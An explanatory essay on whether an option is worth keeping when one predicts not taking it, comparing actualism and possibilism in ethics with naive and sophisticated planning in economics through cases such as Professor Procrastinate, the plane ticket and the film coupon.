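# Whether an Option Is Worth Keeping If You Predict You Will Not Take It: Actualism, Possibilism, and Naive and Sophisticated Planning

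## The problem of an option that will not be taken

Many acts matter mainly for what they allow a person to do later. Buying a plane ticket allows her to board the plane, and enrolling in a course allows her to sit the exam. Sometimes, though, she can foresee that she will not take the later step. Philosophers and economists have both asked what the earlier act is worth in that case. Its value could depend on either the best use she could make of the later opportunity or the use she will actually make of it.

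In ethics the two answers are called possibilism and actualism. Economists make a similar distinction between naive and sophisticated planners, which goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). It concerns people who make plans that they will later want to abandon.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the philosophical debate to Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do for his class is to open the window and shut the door. He ought to do both, so he ought to do each. But if an act is obligatory only when it does more good than every alternative, each of these acts must do more good than the other, which is impossible. Some replies assign each act a time and compare it only with what the agent could do at that time.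 Harold Zellner showed in 1972 that this is not enough. In his example, a lecturer does best if he travels to campus and teaches, second best if he lends his car to two people for a date, and worst if he travels to campus and skips his class, which is what he would do once he got there. Travelling to campus is part of the best course open to him, but lending the car would do more good.

### The review case

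Most writers on the subject now work with an example of the same shape, Professor Procrastinate. Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, introduced it in an essay of 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave their own version in 1986. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks somebody else, gets mediocre comments and ends up with a second-rate offer. If she accepts and then writes nothing, the student gets no offer at all. The example usually comes with only a ranking of these outcomes, but figures make the reasoning easier to follow:

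| Today | Later | Result for the student | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Review | First-rate offer | 10 |
| Accept | Do not review | No offer | 0 |
| Decline | Do not review | Second-rate offer | 6 |

Procrastinate correctly predicts that if she accepts, she will not write the review. Nothing would prevent her from writing it. She would have the time and the skill, and she would write it if she sat down to it, but she would keep choosing to do something else.

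A decision tree represents a problem like this as a series of forks. Each fork is a choice, each branch is an act, and each complete path ends in a value. Procrastinate chooses today whether to accept or decline. If she accepts, she chooses later whether to review. The set of options that a present choice leaves open for a later one is its menu. Accepting leads to a menu of two items, reviewing and not reviewing, while declining leads to a menu of only one. Accepting therefore makes reviewing a preserved option, meaning one that stays available later because of what she does now.

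Whether an option is on the menu depends on what the agent will be able to do. Goldman's *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976) defines this ability. A person is able now to do something later if there is a chain of acts leading up to it such that she can do the first now and will be able to do each later one once she has done those before it. Goldman's example is a can of Coke in a vending machine down the hall. She can get up, walk to the machine, put in a quarter and take out the can. If she types at her desk for another minute, someone else will buy the last can and she will no longer have the option.

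What, then, is accepting worth? It is worth 10 if the measure is what Procrastinate could do afterwards and 0 if the measure is what she will do. The first figure is the best-use value of the menu, the second its predicted-use value. Declining is worth 6 on either measure, so the choice between the measures settles whether she should accept. (Her forecast need not be certain for the question to arise. If she gave herself a chance *p* of writing the review, accepting would have an expected value of 10*p*, which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above 0.6.)

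Two diagrams in the same article show how the two measures can give different answers. A faculty member, Jones, can go to the office or stay at home. At the office she could attend a meeting and cast the deciding vote for a language requirement that the college ought to have, which would be the best course open to her. But she doesn't know that the requirement is on the agenda. If she went in, she would skip the meeting and talk to a student instead, wrongly conclude that he was faking his psychological troubles, and discourage him from seeking the help he needs. At home she would prepare her lectures. Goldman first draws a tree of the acts that Jones could perform, and on that tree going to the office looks right. She then redraws it, marking which act Jones would perform after each earlier one, and the marks lead from the office to the student's breakdown. The second diagram keeps all the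 branches, and the dispute is over whether the marks bear on what Jones ought to do.

The answer also depends on which options one compares. A blog post on the debate, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes Jackson and Pargetter on the difference between evaluating options and selecting which options to evaluate. In the review case, the options are the two things Procrastinate can do today, accept and decline. If "accept and then review" were a single option, it would be worth 10 on any method of evaluation, because it already includes the review. Whether Procrastinate can choose that whole course today is a separate question about control over one's later acts.

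### What an untaken option costs

Many options go unused without causing a problem. Comparing what the agent will do if she has the option with what she would do without it helps show when an unused option does cause one.

In a variant of the review case, the student has a second reader who steps in if Procrastinate sends nothing by the end of the week. Accepting and not reviewing is then worth 6, the same as declining, so Procrastinate loses nothing by keeping the option to review. Her prediction that she won't review is therefore no reason to decline, but if the option is valued only by its predicted use, she has no reason to accept either.

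Now suppose that the wait does the student some harm, so that accepting and not reviewing is worth 5. Keeping the option then results in a loss of 1. In the original case the loss is the full 6, because a student who is counting on Procrastinate asks nobody else. Procrastinate writes no review whether she accepts or declines, so the loss comes entirely from holding the option open. Christopher Woodard's plane ticket example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, works the same way. Smith would do best to buy the ticket and fly, but she is afraid of flying and would not board. If she buys it, she loses the fare and still does not fly. Goldman describes a similar case, in which a lazy professor considers volunteering to run the department's job placement service. He could do it superbly but would in fact neglect it, and a hardworking colleague would have taken the post if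 he had not volunteered.

A good option can be harmful to have if it comes with a worse one that the person will choose instead. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, illustrates the debate with a man, Gifre, and a bag of cookies. He would do best to eat one and put the bag away, second best to eat none, and worst to eat them all. He could stop after one, but if he eats one, the taste will lead him to finish the bag and make himself sick. Nothing he resolves beforehand would change this. In Goldman's similar example, someone choosing a sibling's birthday present can buy a record, which the sibling would like best, or a book. The buyer would send the book, but would grow so fond of the record that they would keep it and have no money left for another present.

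PhilPapers defines the cases at issue between actualists and possibilists by a pattern that fits both the plane ticket and the cookies. The agent could do something well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well is best, not doing it is second best, doing it badly is worst, and she would do it badly. The two cases differ in practice, however. A cheaper ticket would shrink Smith's loss, and a free one would remove it. Free cookies would not help Gifre, because his trouble is what he does once he has started eating. He therefore has a reason to want the bag out of the house, whereas Smith, if she can get a ticket for free, has no such reason to want the airline to refuse her one.

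### Why it goes untaken

We can predict that someone will not take an option without knowing why, and depending on the reason, the two valuations may agree. Procrastinate might drop the review because something more serious comes up, such as a student in danger whom only she can help. If helping that student is better by the standards she holds today, it becomes the best use of her time, and the best-use value of accepting counts the same act as the other valuation does.

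The two measures also agree if an illness would leave her unable to write, because reviewing is then not one of her options and neither measure counts it. Goldman makes a related point with a teacher who has promised his class a list of paper topics for Wednesday and arrives without one. He can no longer hand it over, so by the principle that "ought" implies "can", it is no longer true that he ought to. He went wrong on Tuesday night, when he could still have kept his promise.

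Forgetting and ignorance are harder to classify. A professor who accepts and then forgets has not lost the ability to review in any ordinary sense, and her wishes have not changed, so a reminder would be enough. Jones at the office lacks a piece of information, and her character is not at fault either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds lack of dexterity and the inability to comprehend a future act to the possible reasons an agent would fail, but it concentrates on imperfect character because actualists and possibilists disagree most sharply about those cases.

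Imperfect character can involve either a change of preference or weakness. Goldman imagines a political radical who takes a post at a university where the social climate would turn him into a conservative. When he later declines to join protests he could have joined, he will not think that he has failed. The weak agent, who watches television while still believing that the review is the best thing she could be doing, does think that she has failed. In a survey of economic work on changing utility functions, Shefrin (2025) gives procrastination as an example of people appearing to change their minds, since they put a task off until tomorrow and then put it off again when tomorrow comes. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, had complained that economists discussed inconsistency over time without dealing directly with self-control, which Shefrin and Thaler regarded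 as the essence of the problem.

The distinction between weakness and changing preferences matters for the figures in the table, which rank the outcomes by Procrastinate's preferences today. If she is weak, she will rank them the same way next month and will be failing by her own standards. If her preferences change, she will rank them differently by then, and one could fairly ask why today's ranking should take priority. Both valuations use today's ranking, but they differ over which later act's value to take from the table.

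### Four answers

Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action she can carry out over time. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because things would in fact go better if she declined than if she accepted. A naive planner in her position chooses the plan that is best by her present standards, which is to accept and then review, and accepts believing that she will carry it out. A sophisticated planner rules out the plans she predicts she will not follow, and declines because that is the best remaining plan.

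In metaphysics, "actualism" is the view that everything that exists is actual, so there are no merely possible things. That view is unrelated to actualism in ethics.

The philosophers' distinction between actualism and possibilism is not the same as the economists' distinction between sophisticated and naive planning, although the two give matching verdicts here. The naive planner has a false belief. *Myopic Separability*, a paper on the theory of consumer choice, describes her as planning by her present preferences and ignoring the possibility that her later ones will differ. A possibilist need not make this mistake. He can agree that Procrastinate will never write the review and still say that she ought to accept, since she could write it and it is up to her whether she does. Actualism and sophisticated planning can also give different verdicts, because actualism depends on what the agent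 would do and sophisticated planning depends on what she foresees. On Goldman's view, Jones ought to stay at home even though she has no way of knowing what would go wrong at the office, but Goldman allows that going in might be right from Jones's own point of view. Procrastinate's forecast is accurate, so the two give the same verdict in her case.

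## How naive and sophisticated planners value a menu

People can abandon a plan even when nothing has surprised them since they made it. Strotz traced this to how they weigh the near future against the distant future. He imagined someone with a fixed stock of something to consume over a period, like a passenger rationing fresh water on a long voyage, who knows the future for certain. She gives the enjoyment at each date a weight, and her best plan spreads the stock so that a little more consumption would add the same weighted enjoyment at every date.

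The weight a planner gives to a future pleasure can depend on its date or on how far away it is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next 26 September. He might care about it especially because that day is his birthday, and this reason will be just as strong when the day arrives. Or he might care about it less because it is months away, and this reason weakens as the months pass. Only weighting by distance can lead him to depart from his earlier plan.

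To see why, write λ(*d*) for the weight that a person gives to enjoyment at a distance of *d* years, with λ(0) = 1. In 1956 she divides her stock between 1957 and 1958, and the later year counts for λ(2)/λ(1) as much as the earlier one. When 1957 arrives, the two years are at distances 0 and 1, and the ratio is λ(1)/λ(0). If the two ratios differ, she will want to move some consumption from one year to the other. She will stand by her plans at every date only if λ(*d*+1)/λ(*d*) is the same number *k* at every distance, which makes λ(*d*) equal to *k* multiplied by itself *d* times. This is discounting at a constant rate. Anyone who discounts by distance in some other way will revise her plans as time passes, at least if she can shift consumption in small amounts. (If she has only a few large options, a slight change in the weights may not alter her choice.)

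Strotz supposed that the weight most people give to a future benefit falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then levels off. Such a person plans to start saving next month, but when next month comes, she postpones it by another month.

Economists now often use a simpler version of this pattern, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968. The present has a weight of 1, and later periods have weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ represents ordinary discounting at a constant rate, while a β below 1 further reduces the weight of everything after the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call such preferences present-biased. In their example, a person chooses between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Suppose δ is 1 and β is one half. On 1 February, both dates are in the future, so the seven hours weigh 3.5 and the eight hours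 weigh 4, and she prefers the earlier date. On 1 April, the seven hours weigh 7 and the eight hours still weigh 4, so she puts the work off.

Strotz described two remedies for a person who notices that her later choices will conflict with her present plan. One is precommitment, which means removing or penalising later options now so that the later choice matches the plan. Strotz had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities makes people bind themselves less often and makes them willing to pay for a wider choice later. The other remedy, for people who cannot bind themselves, is sophisticated planning, which he called consistent planning. The naive planner is Strotz's "spendthrift", who never notices the conflict.

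### Two values for one menu

Both planners have to put a value on the menu that a present act leaves for later. Call the menu *M*. Let *u*(*x*) be the value of an option *x* by the agent's present standards, and let *c*(*M*) be the option that she predicts she will choose from *M*. Then:

best-use value of *M* = the maximum of *u*(*x*) over all *x* in *M*

predicted-use value of *M* = *u*(*c*(*M*))

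A naive planner acts on a menu's best-use value, and a sophisticated planner acts on its predicted-use value. Her later preferences affect the predicted-use value only through *c*(*M*). Since *c*(*M*) is one of the options in *M*, the predicted-use value is never higher than the best-use value.

Adding an option *y* to the menu cannot lower its best-use value, because the new value is the larger of the old maximum and *u*(*y*). The value rises if *y* is better than everything already in *M*, and otherwise it stays the same.

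Adding an option *y* to a menu *M* can raise or lower the menu's predicted-use value. Suppose *M* contains a single option worth 6. If the agent would choose *y* instead, the value rises to 10 if *y* is worth 10 and falls to 0 if *y* is worth 0. If she would still choose the old option, the value stays at 6 whatever *y* is worth. When her later choice follows a fixed ranking of the options, she will either switch to *y* or choose as she would have without it, so adding an option to a single menu does harm only if she would take it.

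In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) describe a person by how she ranks menus. They take as an axiom that when two menus are combined, the result is exactly as good to her as one of the two, because whatever she later chooses will come from one of them. For a planner whose tastes never change, the combined menu is as good as the better of the two, but for a sophisticated planner it may be only as good as the worse.

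An observer can use this to infer what someone expects of herself. In one of Gul and Pesendorfer's examples, a consumer can keep her wealth in a form she can spend at any time, or in one that commits her to spending little now and more later. If she strictly prefers the second, she must expect that she would spend early if she could. A naive planner would see no reason to prefer it, since she expects to follow her present plan anyway.

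### Working backwards from the last choice

Often the later choice leads to further choices, and the agent has to predict those too. She can do this by backward induction. She starts at the last forks in the decision tree, predicts which branch she will prefer when she reaches each one, and crosses out the others. Each of these forks now leads to a single result, so she can do the same at the forks just before them. When she has worked back to the present, she uses her present preferences to compare the remaining paths.

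A naive planner does not rule out paths she would later abandon. She takes the first step of the path she now likes best, and at the next fork she chooses again according to the preferences she has then.

Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) gives the example of a potential addict deciding whether to try a drug. He would most like to enjoy it for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. Once he has started, though, he will prefer to go on. If he is a sophisticated planner, he works backwards from that later choice, sees that starting would lead to addiction because he wouldn't stop, and abstains. If he is a naive planner, he starts with the intention of stopping and becomes an addict.

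The ranking of outcomes is the same as in the review case, but the addict's preference will change only if he takes the drug, whereas Strotz's consumer will change her mind merely because time passes. By abstaining, the addict avoids both the bad outcome and the preference that would lead to it.

The sophisticated man's abstinence depends on an option that he never takes. If he could not continue after the trial period, he would try the drug and then stop. His choice therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard condition on rational choice which requires that a person who chooses something from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows that people with consistent preferences over time always satisfy this condition in choosing when to do a task. A violation is evidence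 of inconsistent preferences, and the kind of violation can show whether the person foresees them, as the film example below illustrates.

Sometimes foresight makes no difference to what a person does. Pollak showed this in 1968 for savers whose enjoyment of consumption is logarithmic. Suppose a woman has 12 units to consume over three periods, with β one half and δ equal to 1. In the first period she maximises

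ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃).

If she is naive, she consumes 6 and plans to consume 3 in each of the later periods. In the second period, however, she gives the third only half the weight of the second, so she divides the remaining 6 into 4 and 2. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will divide whatever she saves, *s*, into two thirds and one third. She therefore values her savings ½ ln(9/8) less than the naive planner, who expects to divide them equally. This difference is the same whatever *s* is, so it gives her no reason to save more or less, and she also consumes 6, 4 and 2.

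Naive and sophisticated agents may save different amounts if their utility is not logarithmic. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) study a family of utility functions in which θ measures how strongly people resist shifting consumption between periods, with θ = 1 for logarithmic utility. The sophisticated agent saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below. This holds whatever pattern of discounting makes their plans inconsistent, but not if the model includes risky wages or limits on borrowing.

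Backward induction also needs a rule for ties. Suppose the potential addict, once he had started, would be exactly indifferent between stopping and going on. His later preferences would not determine *c*(*M*), but the choice matters a great deal to him now because one result is the best he can imagine and the other is the worst. Gul and Pesendorfer let the planner count on whichever tied option is better by his original preferences, so he would start. O'Donoghue and Rabin study people deciding when to do something, and assume that they do it at once if indifferent. Freeman assumes that a person always breaks a given tie in the same way, whatever else is on the menu. Without such a rule, there may be several sophisticated plans. Selden and Wei (2015) point out in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* that this can happen even when there is only one naive plan.

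Ties cause a worse problem when the options vary continuously. Suppose the man can also choose how much of the drug to try. He enjoys a larger amount more, and he will stop afterwards if the amount is below some limit and go on otherwise. Then no amount is best, because for any amount below the limit there is a slightly larger one, still below it, that is better, and the limit itself leads to addiction. If he could count on stopping when he is indifferent, he could take exactly the limit and the problem would disappear. But in a longer series of choices this can fail, because in the first period he may want a later tie broken one way, and in the second period he may want it broken the other way.

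Peleg and Yaari gave an example in 1973 in which such difficulties leave Strotz's consistent planner without a well-defined plan. They treated the person at each date as a separate player in a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only her own. Gul and Pesendorfer later showed that the problem extends to β-δ preferences when consumption can take any value in a range, there are more than three periods, and the person would always gain from binding herself between some pair of very similar plans. With a finite number of options and a rule for breaking ties, backward induction always produces an answer. It also gives a unique solution for the savers in Groneck and colleagues' model, who choose from a continuous range but plan for only a finite number of periods.

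### One film in four weeks

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare naive and sophisticated planners in a problem where a person must do something exactly once and can decide each week only whether to do it now. In their example, she has a coupon for one film, to use on one of the next four Saturdays. The cinema will show a mediocre film this week, then a good one, a great one and finally one with Johnny Depp, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her respectively. She enjoys a film as she watches it, β is one half and δ is 1, so on any Saturday she gives a later film half its value.

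| Saturday | Value of going now | Value of waiting, naive | Value of waiting, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 13 | – | – |

The naive agent always compares the current film with the best one still to come. On the first Saturday she compares 3 now with the 6.5 (half of 13) she expects from the last film, so she waits. On the second Saturday she waits again, since 6.5 is more than 5. On the third the great film is worth 8 to her, which is more than 6.5, so she goes, although she had planned all along to see the last film.

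The sophisticated agent reasons backward. If she still has the coupon on the third Saturday, she will use it to see the great film, which will be worth 8 to her that day, while waiting will be worth 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore get her the great film, but it is worth only 4 to her at that point, so she would see the good film, worth 5. Waiting on the first Saturday would therefore get her the good film, which is worth 2.5 to her that day, so she sees the mediocre film, which is worth 3.

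Both agents have the same preferences, and on the first Saturday waiting would leave them the same menu. Its best-use value is 6.5, and its predicted-use value is 2.5 for someone who predicts correctly, as the sophisticated agent does. The naive agent wrongly predicts how she will use the coupon, and as a result she sees a film worth 8 instead of one worth 3.

The good film makes the sophisticated agent worse off even though she never sees it. Suppose the cinema closes on the second Saturday. She would still go on the third Saturday if she had not gone before, so on the first Saturday waiting is worth 4 to her, and she waits and sees the great film. If the cinema is open on the second Saturday, she sees the mediocre film on the first and loses 5. This doesn't contradict the rule that an extra item on a menu does harm only if the agent would take it. She would take the good film if she waited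 until the second Saturday, and she goes a week earlier to avoid this.

### The same numbers as costs

Now suppose she can see a film on three of the four Saturdays but has to spend the other one writing a report for work. The report is worth the same to her employer whenever she writes it, and the reward comes later. The numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 now measure what she loses by writing it on each Saturday, so a lower number is better.

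| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, naive | Cost of waiting, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 13 | – | – |

On each of the first three Saturdays, the naive agent prefers to write the report the following week and believes she will. She ends up writing it on the last Saturday and misses the film she most wanted to see. On the second Saturday, the sophisticated agent knows that if she waits, she will put the report off again on the third and lose 13 on the fourth, which she currently counts as a loss of 6.5. She would rather lose 5 now, so she writes the report. Because she can rely on herself to do this, she can take the first Saturday off. Foresight reduces her loss from 13 to 5, although she would have lost only 3 by writing the report on the first Saturday.

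The naive agent would do much better if she could not write on the second Saturday. On the first Saturday, her lowest later cost would be 8, which she would count as 4, so she would write the report immediately at a cost of 3. When the second Saturday is available, she plans to use it, doesn't, and finishes on the fourth. Freeman proves more generally that adding an opportunity the agent doesn't use can make a naive agent finish later but never earlier, and a sophisticated agent finish earlier but never later.

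Foresight can even make someone act sooner than she would if she had no present bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss the sports broadcast on whichever day she chooses. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, and the broadcasts are worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. Without present bias, she would value writing it at 9 on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 5 on Sunday, so she would choose Saturday. With present bias, she still prefers Saturday when she looks ahead on Friday, but when Saturday comes she would put it off until Sunday. The sophisticated agent foresees this and writes the paper on Friday, while the naive agent writes it on Sunday.

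How much a naive or sophisticated agent can lose depends on whether she faces costs or rewards. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) analyzes the worst cases for tasks with any number of steps. It multiplies present costs and rewards by a factor *b*, which is equivalent to multiplying future ones by β = 1/*b*. When there are only costs, a sophisticated agent never incurs more than *b* times the lowest possible total, while a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When there are only rewards, the naive agent always collects at least 1/*b* of the best possible total, but the sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small fraction of it.

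The gap can be large even if the bias is slight. Suppose β is 0.9 and the agent has 52 weeks to do a task once, at a cost of 1 in the first week that rises by 10 per cent every week. Next week's cost always looks lower than this week's, since 0.9 times 1.1 is 0.99, so the naive agent keeps waiting until the last week, when the cost is about 129. The sophisticated agent would wait one week but not two. Working back from the end, she finds that she would act in any even-numbered week, so she acts in the second, at a cost of 1.1.

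If the same numbers are rewards instead, the naive agent plans to wait for 129 in the last week, but gives in a week early and takes about 117. The sophisticated agent knows she would give in then, so she would take the reward the week before that, because next week's reward, once discounted, is always worth slightly less to her than this week's. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so she takes the reward of 1 in the first week.

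If she could, she would commit herself in the first week to waiting until the last, just as the sophisticated filmgoer would commit herself to the third or fourth film. Without a way to commit herself, she gives up the option to wait because she correctly predicts that she would use it badly.

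## Does a predicted failure remove the reason to keep an option?

A sophisticated planner gives up an option when she predicts that she would misuse it. Few people would criticise her for this if the option is only a film coupon. Giving up the option is harder to defend in Procrastinate's case, because a student needs her help and only her own bad habit would keep her from giving it. If she declines because she would never write the review, she seems to be using a fault as an excuse. Possibilists think that such a fault cannot cancel a duty. Actualists think that she would be wrong to ignore the fault, since the student would suffer if she accepted and then didn't write the review.

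### What she could do and what she would do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard definition of each view. According to possibilism, a person ought to do something at a given time if and only if she can do it then and it is part of the best series of acts she can perform from then until she can no longer act. According to actualism, she ought to do it if and only if she can do it and what would happen if she did is better than what would happen if she did anything else then.

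To decide whether Procrastinate should keep the option to review, possibilists therefore compare 10 with 6, and actualists compare 0 with 6. If accepting also meant giving up some of this value, possibilists would have her give up anything less than 4, because accepting and reviewing would still come to more than 6. Actualists would have her give up nothing to accept, and anything less than 6 to avoid accepting.

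Woodard stresses in *What's wrong with possibilism* that actualists and possibilists can agree on what the agent could do and what she would do. They disagree about which of the acts she can perform count as options when she works out what she ought to do. According to Cohen and Timmerman in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, possibilists hold that the fact that she would not follow through never affects her obligations by itself, while actualists hold that it can. Even for an actualist, it may make no difference. If accepting and not reviewing were worth 7, for instance, Procrastinate ought to accept on either view.

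People sometimes accuse possibilists of naivety. The blog post *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009) claims that they advise us to assume our future selves will do everything they ought. Douglas Portmore, the philosopher whose manuscript the post discusses, replied in the comments that possibilists assume no such thing. Suppose Procrastinate has promised ten reviews before and written none. This record could correct a naive planner's false belief that she will do what she ought, but it would not change a possibilist's mind, because she never held that belief.

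### When keeping the option ends in disaster

If possibilism is true, a person can have a duty to take a step that will lead to the worst outcome available to her. In Woodard's higher-stakes version of the case, Smith could agree now to help at a charity event next weekend, but she would not turn up, and the charity would collapse and a great many people would suffer. However far we lower the value of agreeing and not helping, say from 0 to −1,000, possibilists still compare the best outcome of agreeing (10) with the best outcome of not agreeing (6) and conclude that Smith ought to agree. Woodard finds it very hard to believe that Smith's failure to turn up has no bearing on whether she should agree.

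According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply that a person has conditional as well as unconditional obligations. A driver ought not to speed, but if she is going to speed, she ought to do it on an empty road. Likewise, Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline.

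Michael McKinsey developed a similar idea in 1979 by ranking obligations. The encyclopedia explains his view with an example in which Ben can press one of three buttons or none. The first kills one person, the second kills two and the third kills three. If Ben presses the third, he fails in his primary obligation to press nothing, his secondary obligation to press the first, and his tertiary obligation to press the second. On this view, Procrastinate's primary obligation is to accept and review, and her secondary obligation is to decline.

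These distinctions let a possibilist say that accepting and then failing is worse than declining. But Procrastinate has to give the student one answer, and she has an unconditional obligation to say yes and an obligation to say no if she will not write the review. She will not write it. If she may infer from this that she ought to decline, the possibilist has accepted the actualist's answer. A possibilist can block the inference by saying that writing the review is up to her, so she may not plan around her own neglect as she would plan around the weather. Whether she should give something up to keep the option therefore depends on whether she may take her future conduct as given when she deliberates, and the distinction between two kinds of obligation does not settle that.

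### What a friend should say

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend who knows her habits for advice. It seems clear that the friend should tell her to decline. Goldman, among others, took this to count against possibilism, since it would be odd if giving good advice meant telling people to do what they ought not to do.

Fred Feldman answered in *Doing the Best We Can* (1986), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an adviser also ought to do the best she can, and the best advice may be false. He imagines a contrary child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. Portmore makes the related point that what the friend ought to do depends on what the friend can bring about. The friend has no power to make Procrastinate write, although Procrastinate herself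 does.

Feldman's example proves that advice can be good without being true, but not that the advice to decline is false. An important difference between the cases is that we say "left" to make the child go right, whereas the friend says "decline" because she wants Procrastinate to decline. *Portmore on Possibilism* avoids the complications of advice with an imagined benevolent spectator who knows Procrastinate's flaws and sees her accept. The spectator would be exasperated at her lack of foresight, which suggests that accepting was a bad decision.

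A possibilist can share the exasperation, since he too expects the student to end up without an offer, but he will direct it at Procrastinate's failure to write. He can also agree that the friend should send the student to another reader before Procrastinate can accept, because the friend cannot write the review herself and this is the best she can do. So on either view, other people may have good reason to take an option away from someone who would misuse it. It doesn't follow that the person who would misuse it ought to give it up.

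### The ticket

Woodard considers the plane ticket as a matter of prudence, with only Smith's interests at stake, because advice and blame matter less when nobody else is involved. If the trip is worth $500 to Smith and the ticket costs $200, she would gain $300 by buying it and flying, so possibilists should tell her to buy it. But she would not board, so buying it would lose her $200. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this makes no difference to whether she should buy the ticket. Unless prudence works differently from morality here, the corresponding fact in a moral case should also make a difference to her obligations.

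Zimmerman denies that prudence and morality differ on this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that what the agent can control matters in both. Suppose Smith's friend Fred is waiting at the other end and will be deeply disappointed if she doesn't come. Smith has the same control over boarding the plane as when only her own money was at stake. Zimmerman concludes that she ought to buy the ticket and board in both cases.

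This is consistent, but it accepts the verdict that Woodard thought implausible. A possibilist can add that, given that she won't fly, Smith ought not to buy, but this again raises the problem of which obligation she should act on. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers' intuitions about prudential cases are mixed. Still, of all the objections to possibilism, this one bears most directly on what an option is worth paying for. The fare buys only the chance to fly, and no student or charity has a claim on Smith that she might be trying to avoid. If "ought" is supposed to tell her whether to spend the 200 dollars, it is hard to see how the best possible use of the ticket could justify buying it when she won't use it.

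Woodard also compares Smith's own later choice with someone else's. Suppose Smith's act would leave a decision to Jones, who could do the right thing but would do something disastrous. Almost everyone thinks Smith should take this into account. Even rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results, usually make an exception to prevent a disaster. Possibilists make no such exception for a person's own failures. They can defend the difference by appealing to control again, because Smith can choose for herself but not for Jones. But the charity is no better off if Smith causes its collapse than if Jones does.

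### Reasons on both sides

So far the question has been what a person ought to do, all things considered. But she might still have a reason to keep an option she predicts she will not take, even if the prediction also gives her a stronger reason to let it go. Woodard recommends that people with possibilist sympathies defend this kind of claim.

He distinguishes two kinds of reason. An a-reason depends on how the agent would act later, and a p-reason depends on how she could best act later. Procrastinate has an a-reason to decline, because the student would then get an offer. If p-reasons exist, she also has one to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to her, even though she will never complete that course. Actualists deny that p-reasons ever affect what an agent has most reason to do. Possibilists say the same of a-reasons, at least where the agent's own later acts are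 concerned. A moderate can recognise both kinds and weigh them against each other. She might think that Smith has enough reason to buy the ticket for $5 but not for $200.

Woodard does not find the two extremes equally plausible. Everyone grants that an act's effects can be reasons for or against it, and he thinks it gratuitous to say that they stop counting when the effect is one's own later act. P-reasons are stranger because accepting would not cause the review, so the reason to accept would have to come from its place in a pattern of acts that will not be completed. He leaves open why being part of such a pattern should count in an act's favour, whether the pattern could include other people's acts, and how much weight it should have.

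Suppose you reliably predict that you will not take an option, and holding it has no other benefit. Then only p-reasons can justify giving something up to keep it. Possibilists who say the prediction makes no difference must therefore show that p-reasons exist and explain why they always outweigh competing reasons.

### Getting out of a duty by being unreliable

Actualism has the awkward consequence that Procrastinate has no duty to accept and write the review, simply because she is unreliable, even though a conscientious colleague in her place would have that duty. Critics say this excuses her too easily.

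Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, sharpen the complaint with the case of Gabi, who has 500 dollars and wants a tablet. If she still has the money tomorrow, she will be able to use it to save three lives, but she would buy the tablet instead, whatever she intends today. Gabi knows this, so she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow.

Actualists have to say that Gabi does nothing wrong by buying it today, although she would do wrong if she bought it tomorrow. Timmerman and Swenson combine this with the plausible principle that someone deserves no blame for an act if it is permissible given her evidence and she does it for all the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. It seems to follow that Gabi can escape blame by shopping a day early, even though on both days she could give up a trivial pleasure to save three people.

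Declining in the review case protects the student, but Gabi's early purchase protects nobody, because three people die and she gets her tablet whichever day she buys it. She destroys an option she could have kept by waiting a day for the tablet. The case also depends on her being certain that she would buy it anyway. If there were even a small chance that she would relent, an actualist who took chances into account would tell her to keep the money, since a small chance of saving three lives is worth more than having a tablet a day sooner. People are seldom so sure of their own future selfishness, which may be partly why her excuse sounds so bad.

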